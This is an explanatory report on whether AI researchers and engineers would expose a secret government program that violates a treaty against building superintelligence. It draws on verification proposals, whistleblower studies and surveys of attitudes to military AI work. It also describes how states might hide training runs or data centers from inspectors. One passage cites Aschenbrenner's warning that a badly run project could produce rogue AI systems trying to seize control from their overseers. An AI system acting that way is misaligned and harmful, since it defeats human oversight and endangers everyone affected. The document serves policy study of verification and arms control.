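# AI workers and national security: protest, resignation and willingness to expose a secret program

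## From objecting at work to exposing a state secret

AI workers are the researchers, engineers and other technical staff who build AI systems, most of them at private companies. Some have opposed their employers' sales to armed forces. In 2018, for example, Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Others have resigned because they thought the technology was becoming dangerous. This record interests people who design arms control for AI because they may need workers to take the harder step of exposing a state secret. If states agreed to stop developing the most dangerous systems and one of them continued in secret, the agreement might survive only if someone inside the program spoke up.

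The most capable models come from a handful of companies, often called frontier labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind (Google's London-based AI laboratory) and a few others in the United States and China. Their technical workforce is small. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) counts 2,708 contributors named in six developers' model announcements and papers. Allowing for companies such as Anthropic that publish too little to count, it estimates that the top companies have around 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred people critical to the work. Company headcounts are larger, but they include non-technical staff. OpenAI planned to grow from roughly 4,500 employees, including sales staff, to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace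 with Competitors*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, cautions that many OpenAI employees do support jobs whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff.

Defense ministries mostly buy this technology from the companies. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, since rebranded the Department of War, signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract records that the news site The Intercept sued to obtain. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes from logistics to "warfighting". The Pentagon now runs tools based on those prototypes on its classified networks, which carry information that it is a crime to reveal to people without clearance. In May 2026 the War Department's *Classified Networks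 AI Agreements* named eight suppliers for those networks, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Officials described the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Inks AI Deal With Major Tech Firms*.

The companies get a large customer. The ministry gets software, and under the contracts that Biddle describes, the companies are also expected to help shape how the armed forces use it. An engineer who joined a lab to do civilian research can therefore end up working for a military supplier without changing jobs, and a few colleagues may learn state secrets.

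### What a worker can do

A worker who thinks an employer or a government is doing wrong can respond in ways that range from a private complaint to a serious crime. The responses below are ordered roughly by how much the worker stands to lose and how illegal they are, each with an invented example.

| Act | Hypothetical example | What the worker risks |
|---|---|---|
| Private objection | An engineer tells her manager that a targeting contract is a mistake | Her standing with the manager |
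| Petition | She and 300 colleagues sign an internal letter asking the chief executive to cancel it | A name on a list that management can read |
| Refusal of a task | She declines to adapt a model for drone footage and asks for a transfer | Her promotion, perhaps her job |
| Resignation | She leaves, and tells her team why | Salary, unvested shares, sometimes a work visa |
| Public criticism | She tells a newspaper that the contract is wrong, using only public facts | Future employers; a lawsuit, if she signed a promise not to criticize the company |
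| Disclosure of company secrets | She gives a reporter an internal safety test that the company buried | A suit for breach of confidence, possibly prosecution for taking trade secrets |
| Disclosure of classified information to a lawful overseer | With a clearance, she reports to an inspector general that a classified project exceeds its legal authority | Her clearance and career, even if she follows the rules |
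| Disclosure of classified information to the press | She hands a classified memo about the project to a journalist | Prison |
| Disclosure of classified information to a foreign or international body | She tells treaty inspectors, or a rival state's embassy, where her government has hidden a data center | A long prison sentence, or exile |

The order is only approximate. A well-paid engineer can lose more by resigning than by criticizing the company from inside. A report to an inspector general is legal if it follows the required procedure, while a leak of trade secrets may well be illegal. The report still belongs later in the order than the leak because the worker is handling classified material, and a mistake about who is allowed to receive it can turn a lawful act into a crime.

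A more important boundary runs between public criticism and the disclosure of company secrets. Everything above it is dissent, meaning opposition to an employer's decision, whether private or public. Everything below it is disclosure, meaning passing on information that one is bound to keep secret. The two differ in kind, though people often treat disclosure as a stronger form of dissent. An engineer can resign very publicly without revealing any secrets, while a colleague who has never signed a petition, and whose manager thinks she is content, can copy a secret file.

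Two departures from Google DeepMind in 2026 show how far an employee's dissent can go. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, July 2026) recounts Turner's campaign against Google's AI deal with the Pentagon. He lobbied the senior Google scientist Jeff Dean, wrote a framework of limits and oversight for government contracts in his own time, messaged the chief executive directly when nobody answered, and then left and published his account. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, joined in 2023 to work on routing power through the electrical grid more efficiently. The day after Google announced the classified contract in April 2026, she stopped working, using a combination of sick leave and holiday. In October she resigned, sent colleagues a letter urging them to "stay human", and gave a series of interviews.

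Turner's account comes close to the boundary between objecting at work and exposing a secret, because it repeats what senior people said in private, which an employer would rather keep internal. But Google had announced the contract, so neither of them needed to reveal a state secret to object to it.

### What a state might hide

A secret national program is an AI project that a government runs or directs and hides from other states. The programs discussed here would also break an agreement that the government had joined. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, describes such a program as "a secret Manhattan Project for ASI", or artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. No agreement against building ASI exists, but existing drafts make it possible to say what would count as a violation.

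One possibility is a hidden training run. The draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit training any new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which several existing models exceed, and would monitor runs above 10²². A government could open a data center to inspectors, declare that its chips only run existing models, and use some of them to train a new model over the limit.

It could also build an undeclared data center, perhaps underground or on a military base. The draft would forbid anyone to keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Breaking that rule at scale would involve many people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists researchers, the officials giving the orders, construction crews, maintenance and security staff, chip and energy suppliers, and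 the administrators who process the purchases among those who would know something.

Banned research needs fewer people and leaves less evidence. For example, a dozen scientists might look for a training method that reaches the same ability with far fewer chips. Scher cites an analysis by Barnett, which found that about half of the algorithmic improvements behind Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher calls that amount small enough to be effectively undetectable. Proving that an idea works at full scale takes much more computing capacity, which makes the project easier to notice.

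Research of this kind also makes the other violations easier to hide. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given ability has been falling by two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, a hidden cluster one twenty-seventh of the size could train an equally capable model.

An agreement would depend on finding such programs because each side would fear weakening itself by holding back while its rival continued. Baker and colleagues argue that governments may refuse any limit they cannot check. Suspicion could undermine the agreement even if nobody cheated. Scher and colleagues foresee leaders weighing the chance that a covert project succeeds against the risks of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

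Verification can rely on equipment or on people. Baker and colleagues describe three hardware methods, such as security features in AI chips and devices that tap the traffic between chips, but judge that violators could probably get around these until engineers solve many open problems. Their other three methods are whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence work. Together these are called personnel-based verification, which relies on the fact that large groups find it hard to keep a secret. States could set it up at short notice. Scher ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to uncover covert projects.

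Nobody knows how well whistleblower programs would work. Baker and colleagues say the programs' effectiveness "depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices". Analysts can estimate the number of accomplices from past projects, but their loyalty is much harder to estimate.

### Loyal to whom, and objecting to what

Loyalty covers at least three attachments, to an employer, to colleagues and to a country, and the evidence about AI workers often mixes them. Protest at work most directly tests loyalty to an employer, which may be the weakest of the three, since engineers move between rival labs and a resignation need not end a career. Loyalty to colleagues can lead people to sign petitions their friends have signed, but it can also keep them quiet when speaking would end the whole team's project or expose a friend to prosecution. Someone loyal to their country may think their employer greedy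 and the current government foolish and still find it unthinkable to help a rival state.

Liguori's case shows how little one act can reveal about the others. She is an Italian living in London, and she objected to Google's contracts with the American and Israeli governments. By resigning, she gave up a job at what she had once considered a dream company, but she did not have to act against Italy. If she had been an American with a clearance, deciding whether to tell foreign inspectors about a program her own government considered vital, the same moral conviction would have had much more to overcome. Her resignation is not evidence either way about whether she would have told them.

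Workers also have different motives for objecting. Some fear what AI itself may do, whoever owns it. Some object to a military use, such as choosing targets, but would accept the same model in a hospital. Others distrust a particular government and might accept the same contract under a different one. Biddle distinguishes Liguori from a wave of researchers who had quit over fears that AI might turn against humanity, because her complaint was about how Google's customers were already waging war. But in her letter she also calls the race to deploy AI agents in present-day society "a terrible idea", an objection that goes well beyond military contracts. Turner argues that Google could work with Western democracies without giving in to every demand from President Trump, which sounds more like distrust of one administration than rejection of all defense work.

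These motives lead to different predictions about a secret program. A worker who fears superintelligence has a reason to expose a covert attempt to build it by any country, including her own. A worker who objects to weapons may not feel that pressure if the program looks like basic research and nobody has mentioned a target. For a worker who distrusts the government, the decision depends a good deal on who won the last election. A count of protesters that combines these groups is therefore a misleading guide to how many would speak about a hidden training run.

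Nearly all the evidence on whether AI workers would expose a secret program comes from acts that carry much less personal risk. AI workers have signed petitions, refused tasks, resigned and published appeals, including the 2024 letter in which current and former lab staff asked for a right to warn the public. Those acts can lead to a lost salary, but telling an international body about a classified program run by one's own government can lead to prison. Many people who would sign a letter would not take that risk.

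The share of workers who would expose a secret program is not necessarily lower than the share who protest. The wrong would be greater too, and someone who never cared about a cloud contract might take a terrible risk over a project that she believed could kill everyone. Disclosure also requires fewer people than a successful petition, since a single credible informant could be enough to prompt an inspection. Resignation works against disclosure because it removes potential witnesses. Turner and Liguori have both left Google DeepMind, so they will not be there to see whatever the company does next on classified networks.

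## Three views of what AI workers would do

Writers on AI agreements disagree about whether staff inside a secret national program would expose it. The first view is that somebody would, because many AI researchers fear what they are building and too many people would know. The second is that staff would keep the secret, or at most leave without saying why, because a government can choose whom it lets in. The third is that it depends on what happens to people who talk. Few writers hold only one of these views. Baker and colleagues, for example, give the best numbers in support of expecting someone to talk, but they also raise the most careful doubts and list measures that might make disclosure more likely.

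### Checking through people

The dispute matters because many proposals for AI agreements, or for verifying them, rely on people for information. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Five include whistleblower protections, and four include interviews or human intelligence.

Personnel-based verification uses three methods. Whistleblowers reveal violations on purpose, while interviewees may reveal them by accident if their answers conflict with their colleagues' answers or the government's declarations. Intelligence agencies can recruit sources or intercept messages without the suspected state's cooperation, but other countries find it hard to check what the agencies report.

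Workers can help expose a secret program without knowing the whole plan. Suppose a government declares that a data center spent the spring running an existing chatbot for customers, but a maintenance engineer remembers six weeks in which half the machines did something else. She has never heard of a forbidden training run and doesn't want to betray anyone. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors show her, under supervision, the declarations about her own work and ask whether they match what she saw. A government that wants to cheat must therefore win over everyone who could contradict its declarations, or keep them away from the inspectors, and there are more of these people than there are people who know what the government is hiding.

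### Somebody would talk

The argument that AI workers would expose a secret program starts from their own fear of the technology. Scher and colleagues reason in the notes to their draft agreement that people inside a clandestine training run "may themselves be concerned about the danger from ASI". Most state secrets do not threaten the people who keep them. An engineer who comes to dislike a stealth bomber program still does not expect the aircraft to kill her children, but a researcher who thinks superintelligence could escape human control may expect it to kill his. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task.

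Someone who fears superintelligence also has an answer to the charge of treason. Scher and colleagues treat superintelligence as a threat to every country, including the one that builds it. By their reasoning, an American who reported an American program would be protecting Americans and asking her government only to keep its promise.

The size of the teams matters as much as their beliefs. Baker and colleagues counted the people whom three companies named in the papers describing their models:

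| Model | Developer | Core contributors | All named contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini | Google DeepMind | 712 | 1,254 |

Each company defines a contributor in its own way, so the differences between the rows mean little. All three lists probably leave out people who could notice a violation, such as the staff who build and maintain data centers, and OpenAI's list also omits the Microsoft engineers who ran the computers. If only one in a hundred of Gemini's contributors would report a violation, that would still be a dozen people.

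Hiding a secret AI program from monitoring devices and satellites can increase the number of people who are able to expose it. A government might have to alter AI chips to defeat monitoring devices inside them. One person with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally learn of a change to an existing design, because the software requires approvals and the company tests chips for anomalies. A government that put a data center underwater to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few firms that have built one.

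AI companies have also been bad at keeping secrets. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists, from lab researchers to special forces operators, about how the United States could build superintelligence securely. They call leaks from the labs "extremely common", and recall hearing about proprietary training runs as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers with no official standing. Researchers told them that an expert could pass on some of the most valuable algorithmic ideas in a ten-minute conversation. Harris and Harris, who want the United States to win a race against China, regard this poor secrecy as a disaster, but it would help a treaty inspector.

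In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) take the most confident view. They judge whistleblower programs and interviews "likely to be effective" and cite strong precedent, even though they assume that the violators are states with ample resources. Scher and colleagues add that the possibility of a whistleblower would itself discourage cheating. If so, a count of leakers would miss some of the effect, because leaders might abandon a program for fear of a leak before anyone exposed it.

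The contributor lists are weaker evidence than they seem. They count everyone who helped make a commercial product, including those who worked on safety, languages and customer features. They do not show how few people could have managed the core of it, or how many of those named understood more than their own part. The gossip is weak evidence too. An engineer who tells a friend in San Francisco about a training run may lose her job, but she does not go to prison for it, and she is not accusing her country of anything.

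### They would keep quiet, or leave

People who expect AI workers to stay silent can accept all these numbers. They argue that a government would not staff a secret program by working down a list of contributors. In their view, objectors are a minority of the workforce, and the most determined of them quit, as Turner and Liguori did. Each resignation over a military contract leaves a team that is slightly less opposed to such contracts, and the government would then choose its staff from those who remain.

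Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction that researchers would join a government project. In *IV. The Project*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he forecast that the US government would be running the effort to build superintelligence by some point between late 2026 and 2028. He expected the leading labs to merge, more or less voluntarily, and a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, where they would live with extreme vetting, constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave". He assumes they would consent. "It will be our duty to serve the free world," he writes, and he ends by telling his friends that he will see them in the desert.

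Aschenbrenner warns that a badly run superintelligence project could produce rogue systems that try to seize control from their overseers. But he concludes that a democratic government should build superintelligence before an authoritarian one does. The fear of superintelligence on which Scher and colleagues rely can therefore lead a researcher to join a secret program as well as to report one. Which she does probably depends on whether she thinks the rival is keeping its side of the agreement.

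Harris and Harris expect much the same of the researchers they met. They concede that some would not move to a remote place to live under surveillance. But they say many regard the work as "a calling rather than a job", and they suspect that many of the best would put up with a great deal rather than be left behind. This is an impression from interviews, and Harris and Harris were themselves designing such a project.

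Harris and Harris's interviews contain better evidence for the same conclusion, though they don't make the connection. Several lab employees had come to them as whistleblowers, at some risk to their jobs, because they worried that their companies' security was so poor that foreign states were stealing the models. They broke their employers' confidence to protect what they saw as their country's secrets. Aschenbrenner's history is similar. Harris and Harris recount that he wrote an internal memo criticizing OpenAI's security and that the company later fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information. People can therefore defy a company out of the same patriotism that would keep them quiet inside a government program.

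A state also has ways of watching people that a company lacks. Harris and Harris say a serious program would have to ask each employee where her relatives live and where she has traveled, monitor her communications continuously, and inspect her personal phone and laptop. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Anne Neuberger describes how the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, responded after its contractor Edward Snowden gave classified files to journalists in 2013. As the agency's chief risk officer, she oversaw rules that treated every insider as a possible threat. Two authorized people had to approve any high-risk task, and monitors looked for unusual behavior.

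These controls are easier to apply to a small group, and a small group may be enough. Sella Nevo, who led a study of AI security at the research institute RAND, told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules would cover only the small teams working directly on the most advanced models. Scher and colleagues quote David Luan, who was running Amazon's research lab for general AI in 2025, as saying he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. AI may shrink the group further. Baker and colleagues warn that automation could weaken every method that relies on staff, though they expect some people to remain as managers, builders and overseers. Scher thinks AI systems may be doing a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect.

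Inspectors would also need informants most when a program is small. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centers drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. To find those, inspectors depend more on documents and human sources, but smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. They conclude that as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, the first part of enforcement to fail is finding hidden computing capacity.

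A worker might also fear what a report would lead to. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows other states, as a last resort, to stop a violation by sabotage or by military strikes on the hardware. An engineer who told a foreign inspector where the machines were might be helping an air force target the place where her friends work. Even if she thought the program reckless, she could decide that reporting it would do more harm than staying silent.

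Baker and colleagues are unsure whether workers would stay silent. They rate both whistleblower programs and interviews as having "unclear effectiveness". For whistleblower programs, the unknown is the number and loyalty of the accomplices, and for interviews it is their skill at lying. Baker and colleagues suggest training, rewards and a culture that approves of reporting, but doubt whether these could overcome a government that deliberately divided the work into small compartments and cultivated loyalty. Scher and Thiergart looked at the same methods and the same kind of opponent and judged the methods "likely to be effective", so this is a real disagreement between specialists.

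The argument that AI workers would stay silent doesn't address the most important case, a secret program that violates a treaty. Aschenbrenner was describing a project that the public would know about in outline. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for it, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm its senior officials. He doesn't describe the United States breaking a treaty. People who would gladly join that project might feel differently about one that their government had promised not to start and was denying to its own legislature.

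Recruitment could also be harder than he supposes. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather join a startup than move to rural North Dakota. By some measures, nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, and many of them might never get a security clearance. A senior lab researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the people doing such work at American labs were born abroad. If a government hired only citizens with simple family histories, it would lose much of the talent that made the project worth attempting. Relaxing the rules would let in people with ties to other countries.

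Finally, a program can limit its staff to a trusted few only if it can manage with modest equipment. Aschenbrenner envisioned a few hundred researchers with a trillion-dollar cluster, which no government could build without many thousands of contractors and suppliers. The original Manhattan Project employed almost 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers. It stayed out of the newspapers, but Soviet intelligence had sources inside it.

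### It depends on what protects them

Many of the same writers think that whether a worker talks depends on whom she can tell and what happens to her afterwards. Scher and colleagues want to shift her incentives "away from silence and toward disclosure". Their draft would void any contract that forbids reporting, ban retaliation against informants and their relatives, and have member states offer them asylum. Scher would add rewards modeled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

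The most relevant data come from Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. They took a random sample of 30 whistleblowers from public lists of notable cases, none of them about AI, and read interviews and news reports on each. At least 87% acted partly for moral reasons, while money played a part in 27% of cases. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and fear of it weighed against reporting in more than 40% of cases. Beri and Baker infer that protection would bring more people forward. That is plausible, but their sample cannot confirm it because it includes only people who spoke up, succeeded and became well known. It leaves out the colleagues who knew and said nothing, whom protection would have to persuade.

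Unlike someone who reports fraud at a bank, an informant who exposes a secret national program would be accusing the government that ought to protect her. A government that had already broken the agreement's main rule would have little reason to respect its article on retaliation. Asylum in another country avoids that problem, but a loyal citizen may see accepting it as defection. Scher and colleagues recognize a similar problem with offering informants money, which critics might regard as paying people to betray their countries.

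### Where the views part

These positions differ on seven questions of fact, listed roughly in the order a worker would face them, from first feeling uneasy to talking to an inspector. One credible informant could be enough to expose a secret program, so it stays secret only if everyone who could contradict the official story stops at some point before talking.

1. How many AI workers object? If half the workforce opposed a program of this kind, a government could hardly assemble 300 capable people without including some opponents. If 2% did, careful hiring might exclude them all. Surveys give rough figures, though more often about weapons and defense contracts than about secret research.

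2. Do the objectors act? An opinion costs nothing to hold. Anyone who predicts exposure from a survey has to assume that some of the people who expressed a concern would accept a personal loss because of it.

3. When they act, do they reveal secrets? The useful evidence here is what people who left AI companies actually told the public, and what they kept to themselves even when they believed that lives were at stake.

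4. Does objection survive classification? Google's staff could organize because they could read about the contract and talk to one another. A cleared worker may be unable to find out whether anyone else in the building shares her doubts. Some people do speak from that position: 43% of Beri and Baker's cases concerned government bodies, intelligence was the most common field at 20%, and the NSA appears three times. A list of famous whistleblowers cannot show how many others with clearances stayed silent.

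5. Does it extend to one's own country? Those who expect silence think that a worker's objections would fade if she believed a rival was also cheating. Those who expect exposure think that fear of superintelligence would outweigh nationality.

6. Who would be inside? The staff might be volunteers from the frontier labs, who have grown up with open argument and loose talk, or career weapons scientists who have held clearances for 20 years. They might be a handful of managers supervising AI systems. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort devoted to frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, which would leave a government recruiting from the people least troubled by the ban. But those who turned it down would know something as well. A researcher who declines a vague offer from a defense laboratory, and then notices that three former colleagues have stopped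 publishing, could give inspectors a lead without ever having been inside.

7. What does protection change? It can help only those who want to speak and hold back out of fear, and nobody knows how large that group is. Some of them would also need to believe that speaking would achieve something. Doubt that anyone would act was an obstacle in at least 40% of Beri and Baker's cases, and the draft by Scher and colleagues might not dispel it. An inspection would require consensus on an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft protects informants' names, but it also has the treaty's technical body pass the information it receives to both governments. In a team of 40, the content of a report might be enough to identify the person who made it.

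## What surveys of AI workers found about defense work

A government that wanted to keep opponents out of a secret program would first need to know how common they are. Petitions and resignations are a poor measure because they miss people who disapproved but did nothing. Four teams have asked AI researchers, engineers or students what they think of military work, and two also asked what people would do if their own employer took it on.

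For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues emailed a survey in September and October 2019 to 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading AI research conferences. Four-fifths of respondents worked in academia and about a third in industry, with some working in both.

Aiken, Kagan and Page surveyed company staff for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, and published the results in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (2020). They searched LinkedIn for people with AI skills at AI companies in six American metropolitan areas, and emailed about 4,000 of them between March and May 2020. Most respondents worked for companies with more than 10,000 employees.

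RAND's *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports the results of the largest survey. The Pentagon's AI center and its Office of Net Assessment paid for it, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Exploring Civil-Military Views Regarding AI and Related Technologies*. Ryseff wrote in the plan for recruiting respondents that employees of large technology companies were signing petitions and sometimes walking out, which had directly affected the Defense Department. RAND surveyed engineers at three Silicon Valley corporations, graduates of top computer science departments and engineers at defense contractors. A later CSET summary, which compares RAND's results with those of Aiken and colleagues, dates RAND's survey to 2021.

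The only recent survey of the four covers people entering the industry. In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) asked computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. They recruited through university departments, professors and Reddit, so the response rate is unknown.

| Survey | Date | Answers | Response rate | What people answered about |
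|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Autumn 2019 | 524 | 17% | Whether other researchers should work on three military or intelligence uses |
| Aiken and colleagues | Spring 2020 | 160 | 4% | Their own willingness to work on Pentagon projects |
| RAND | 2021 | 1,178 | 1.1% | Their comfort with ways the armed forces might use AI |
| Abdalla and colleagues | Published May 2026 | 129 | Unknown | Their concern about military use of their own labor |

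CSET's summary and the original report differ on one entry in the table, the survey by Aiken and colleagues. The summary dates it to 2019 and gives 164 answers and a response rate of 1.4%, which would mean nearly 12,000 invitations. The original report is probably the better guide because it gives the dates and sizes of the separate mailings. The main percentages are the same in both.

### Most objections are to particular uses

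Zhang and colleagues asked respondents whether they supported or opposed researchers in their own country developing a technology for that country's military or intelligence agencies. Each respondent was asked about two of three technologies, picked at random. The questionnaire defined lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can target and fire on their own once a human has activated them, and 58% strongly opposed work on them. For surveillance tools that would help intelligence agencies analyze images, video, sound and text, 20% were strongly opposed, and 6% strongly opposed work on algorithms that would help the military store and transport supplies.

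The average answers follow the same pattern. On a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), the average was −1.3 for weapons, −0.3 for surveillance and 0.5 for logistics. On average, then, respondents mildly favored helping the military with logistics, even though they were told the supplies would include weapons.

Aiken and colleagues first asked whether people felt negative, neutral or positive about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding. Of the 140 who answered, 38% felt positive, nearly 40% neutral and less than a quarter negative. Few felt strongly either way. When asked for the most convincing reason to refuse such work, 59% wrote about doing harm, and when asked for the most convincing reason to accept it, about 65% wrote about doing good, most often for their country.

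Aiken and colleagues used an experiment within the survey to test how much the purpose mattered. They randomly assigned respondents to five groups and gave each group a different imaginary contract that the respondent's employer was considering bidding on. In two of the contracts, the Pentagon wanted machine learning to help predict extreme weather for disaster relief, either in the United States or with allies around the world. In another two, it wanted augmented-reality headsets to make soldiers more effective, either for American forces or with allies. The fifth contract was for back-office administration.

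Of the 21 people who read about US disaster relief, 18 (86%) were willing to work on the project, compared with 8 of the 19 (42%) who read about headsets for American soldiers. Working with allies made no significant difference. The groups had only 19 to 27 members, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 65% to 95% for disaster relief and 23% to 64% for the headsets. The experiment is good evidence that a project's purpose affects willingness to work on it, but it doesn't measure the size of that effect precisely.

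Besides purpose, RAND's researchers varied each scenario's distance from the battlefield, its destructiveness and how closely a person supervised the software. According to CSET's summary, respondents were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with protective and non-battlefield uses, which ranged from auditing payments to intercepting unmanned weapons by force. About a third of Silicon Valley staff were uncomfortable with lethal uses, according to RAND's key findings, which the Argentine military university UNDEF reprinted in *La inteligencia artificial (IA) es clave para el ejército de EEUU*. When AI would use lethal force unsupervised, 71% of respondents were uncomfortable, according to CSET's summary. Many engineers evidently accept that AI may help to kill people as long as a person makes the decision.

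Abdalla and colleagues asked final-year students and recent graduates about "military purposes" in general, without naming a specific use. Of those surveyed, 48% had no concern about their labor serving such purposes, while 30% were concerned or strongly concerned. Several of the concerned students distinguished between uses themselves, saying their comfort would depend on what their own team did, and one would have felt differently about an employer that directly developed arms.

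### What objectors say they would do

Zhang and colleagues then asked people who strongly or somewhat opposed a use what they would do if their organization decided to research that technology for the military. Respondents could choose more than one option, and the options included doing nothing, avoiding the project, complaining to a superior, signing a petition, joining a protest, speaking to the media and resigning.

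Among opponents of autonomous weapons, 75% would avoid the project, 42% would resign or threaten to, and fewer than 1% would do nothing. Zhang and colleagues also report that 31% of researchers would resign or threaten to, but that is a share of everyone who saw the question about weapons, including those who had no objection. Dividing 31 by 42 shows that about 74% of respondents opposed the work, 58% strongly and roughly 16% somewhat.

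Of 100 typical respondents, about 74 oppose research on autonomous weapons, about 55 would keep away from the project, 31 would resign or threaten to, and 25 would speak out publicly to the media or online. Each person was asked about only two of the three technologies, so at most about 350 people answered about weapons, and the 31% who would resign or threaten to represent little more than 100 people.

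These are stated intentions, which are easier to express than to act on. The option "resign or threaten to resign" covers both people who would leave and people who would mention resigning in a meeting and stay. Most respondents were academics, many at universities that were never likely to build such weapons, and some were doctoral students with no long career at one employer to give up. The answers are much more useful as a measure of how strongly people feel than as a forecast of what they would do.

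Company staff gave milder answers. Aiken and colleagues asked everyone in their experiment what they would do if their employer bid on the contract. Among the 46 people who read about headsets for soldiers, the most common choice was to avoid the project. Some said they would also express concern to a superior. Across all five contracts, the fewest people chose public protest, resignation, or speaking out publicly against the bid, the actions with the most serious consequences for a worker. People who liked a project were more willing to volunteer for it than people who disliked a project were to avoid it.

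Part of the gap between the two surveys comes from the questions. One survey asked about a headset and the other about a weapon that picks its own targets. In one, the employer was only considering a bid and could still change its mind. Zhang and colleagues also asked only opponents about their plans, while Aiken and colleagues included people who approved of the contract. But the answers come in the same order in both surveys, with keeping out of the project well ahead of resigning or going public.

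Declining a project, like resigning, costs a treaty inspector a potential witness. It also spares managers the trouble of identifying objectors, who remove themselves.

The students' answers allow a rough comparison between their stated concerns and where they applied for jobs. Abdalla and colleagues asked first which companies people had applied to and only later about their ethical concerns, which covered working conditions, the environment, privacy and mental health as well as military use. When the two conflicted, for example when someone worried about military use but had applied to Amazon or Google's parent company, the survey software showed them examples of the company's conduct and prompted them to comment. Only 55% of these respondents said they had become less likely to apply. Others mentioned salary, prestige, a desperate job market, or the thought that somebody else would take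 the job. When all respondents ranked six considerations, pay came first and ethical concerns came last.

A job application is a small commitment, and a student with no income has a better excuse for applying despite an objection than a senior engineer with savings. Still, this is the only one of the four surveys that compares objections with respondents' past actions, and nearly half of the objections conflicted with an application the respondent had already made.

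### Why the results seem to disagree

Most of the apparent contradiction between the surveys disappears when the answers concern the same military use. The headline figures from Zhang and colleagues suggest that AI researchers reject military work, while those from RAND and from Aiken and colleagues suggest that they accept it. But about 74% of the conference authors Zhang and colleagues surveyed opposed research on weapons that fire on their own, and 71% of RAND's respondents were uncomfortable with AI that used lethal force unsupervised. The two samples had different professional backgrounds and answered differently worded questions, so the similarity is partly chance. Still, it suggests that the engineers in RAND's survey were no more favorable toward such weapons than the conference authors were.

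People who don't build AI also object to autonomous weapons. In a February 2026 poll reported in ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 79% of Americans said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Opposition to autonomous weapons may therefore be the ordinary opinion, and it is a weak sign that someone is a dissenter by temperament.

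The remaining differences come partly from how the questions were worded. Approving of someone else's research, being comfortable with a use of AI, and being willing to do the work oneself are separate attitudes. CSET notes of its own survey and RAND's that people may be comfortable with a military use of AI and still prefer to spend their careers on something else. The reverse also happens, as with the student who worries about military contracts but applies to a contractor anyway.

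Aiken and colleagues surveyed people at American companies, and 81% of those who stated their citizenship were Americans, while only 54% of the respondents to Zhang and colleagues worked in North America, with a third in Europe and 12% in Asia. Their questionnaire inserted the name of each person's country, so a researcher in Paris answered questions about the French armed forces. The results still looked broadly similar across the groups that Zhang and colleagues compared.

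The surveys also conflict on trust. RAND reported that technology workers have little trust in leaders, "even their own", and trust the chief executives of technology companies almost as little as elected officials or the heads of federal agencies. Aiken and colleagues, however, found that more than three-quarters of their respondents trusted their own employer at least a fair amount to develop AI in the public interest, which put employers level with universities at the top of the list. One possible explanation is that "your employer" makes people think of their colleagues, while "chief executive" makes them think of a distant billionaire. If so, an engineer might distrust her company's leaders and still be reluctant to harm the company.

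### What a low response rate allows

RAND's response rate implies that it sent more than 100,000 invitations and that about 99 in every 100 got no response. If people ignored the email because they were busy, those who answered may resemble those who did not, and the low rate need not bias the results. But the results could be badly wrong if people ignored it because they disliked the Pentagon, or because they held a clearance and avoided such questions.

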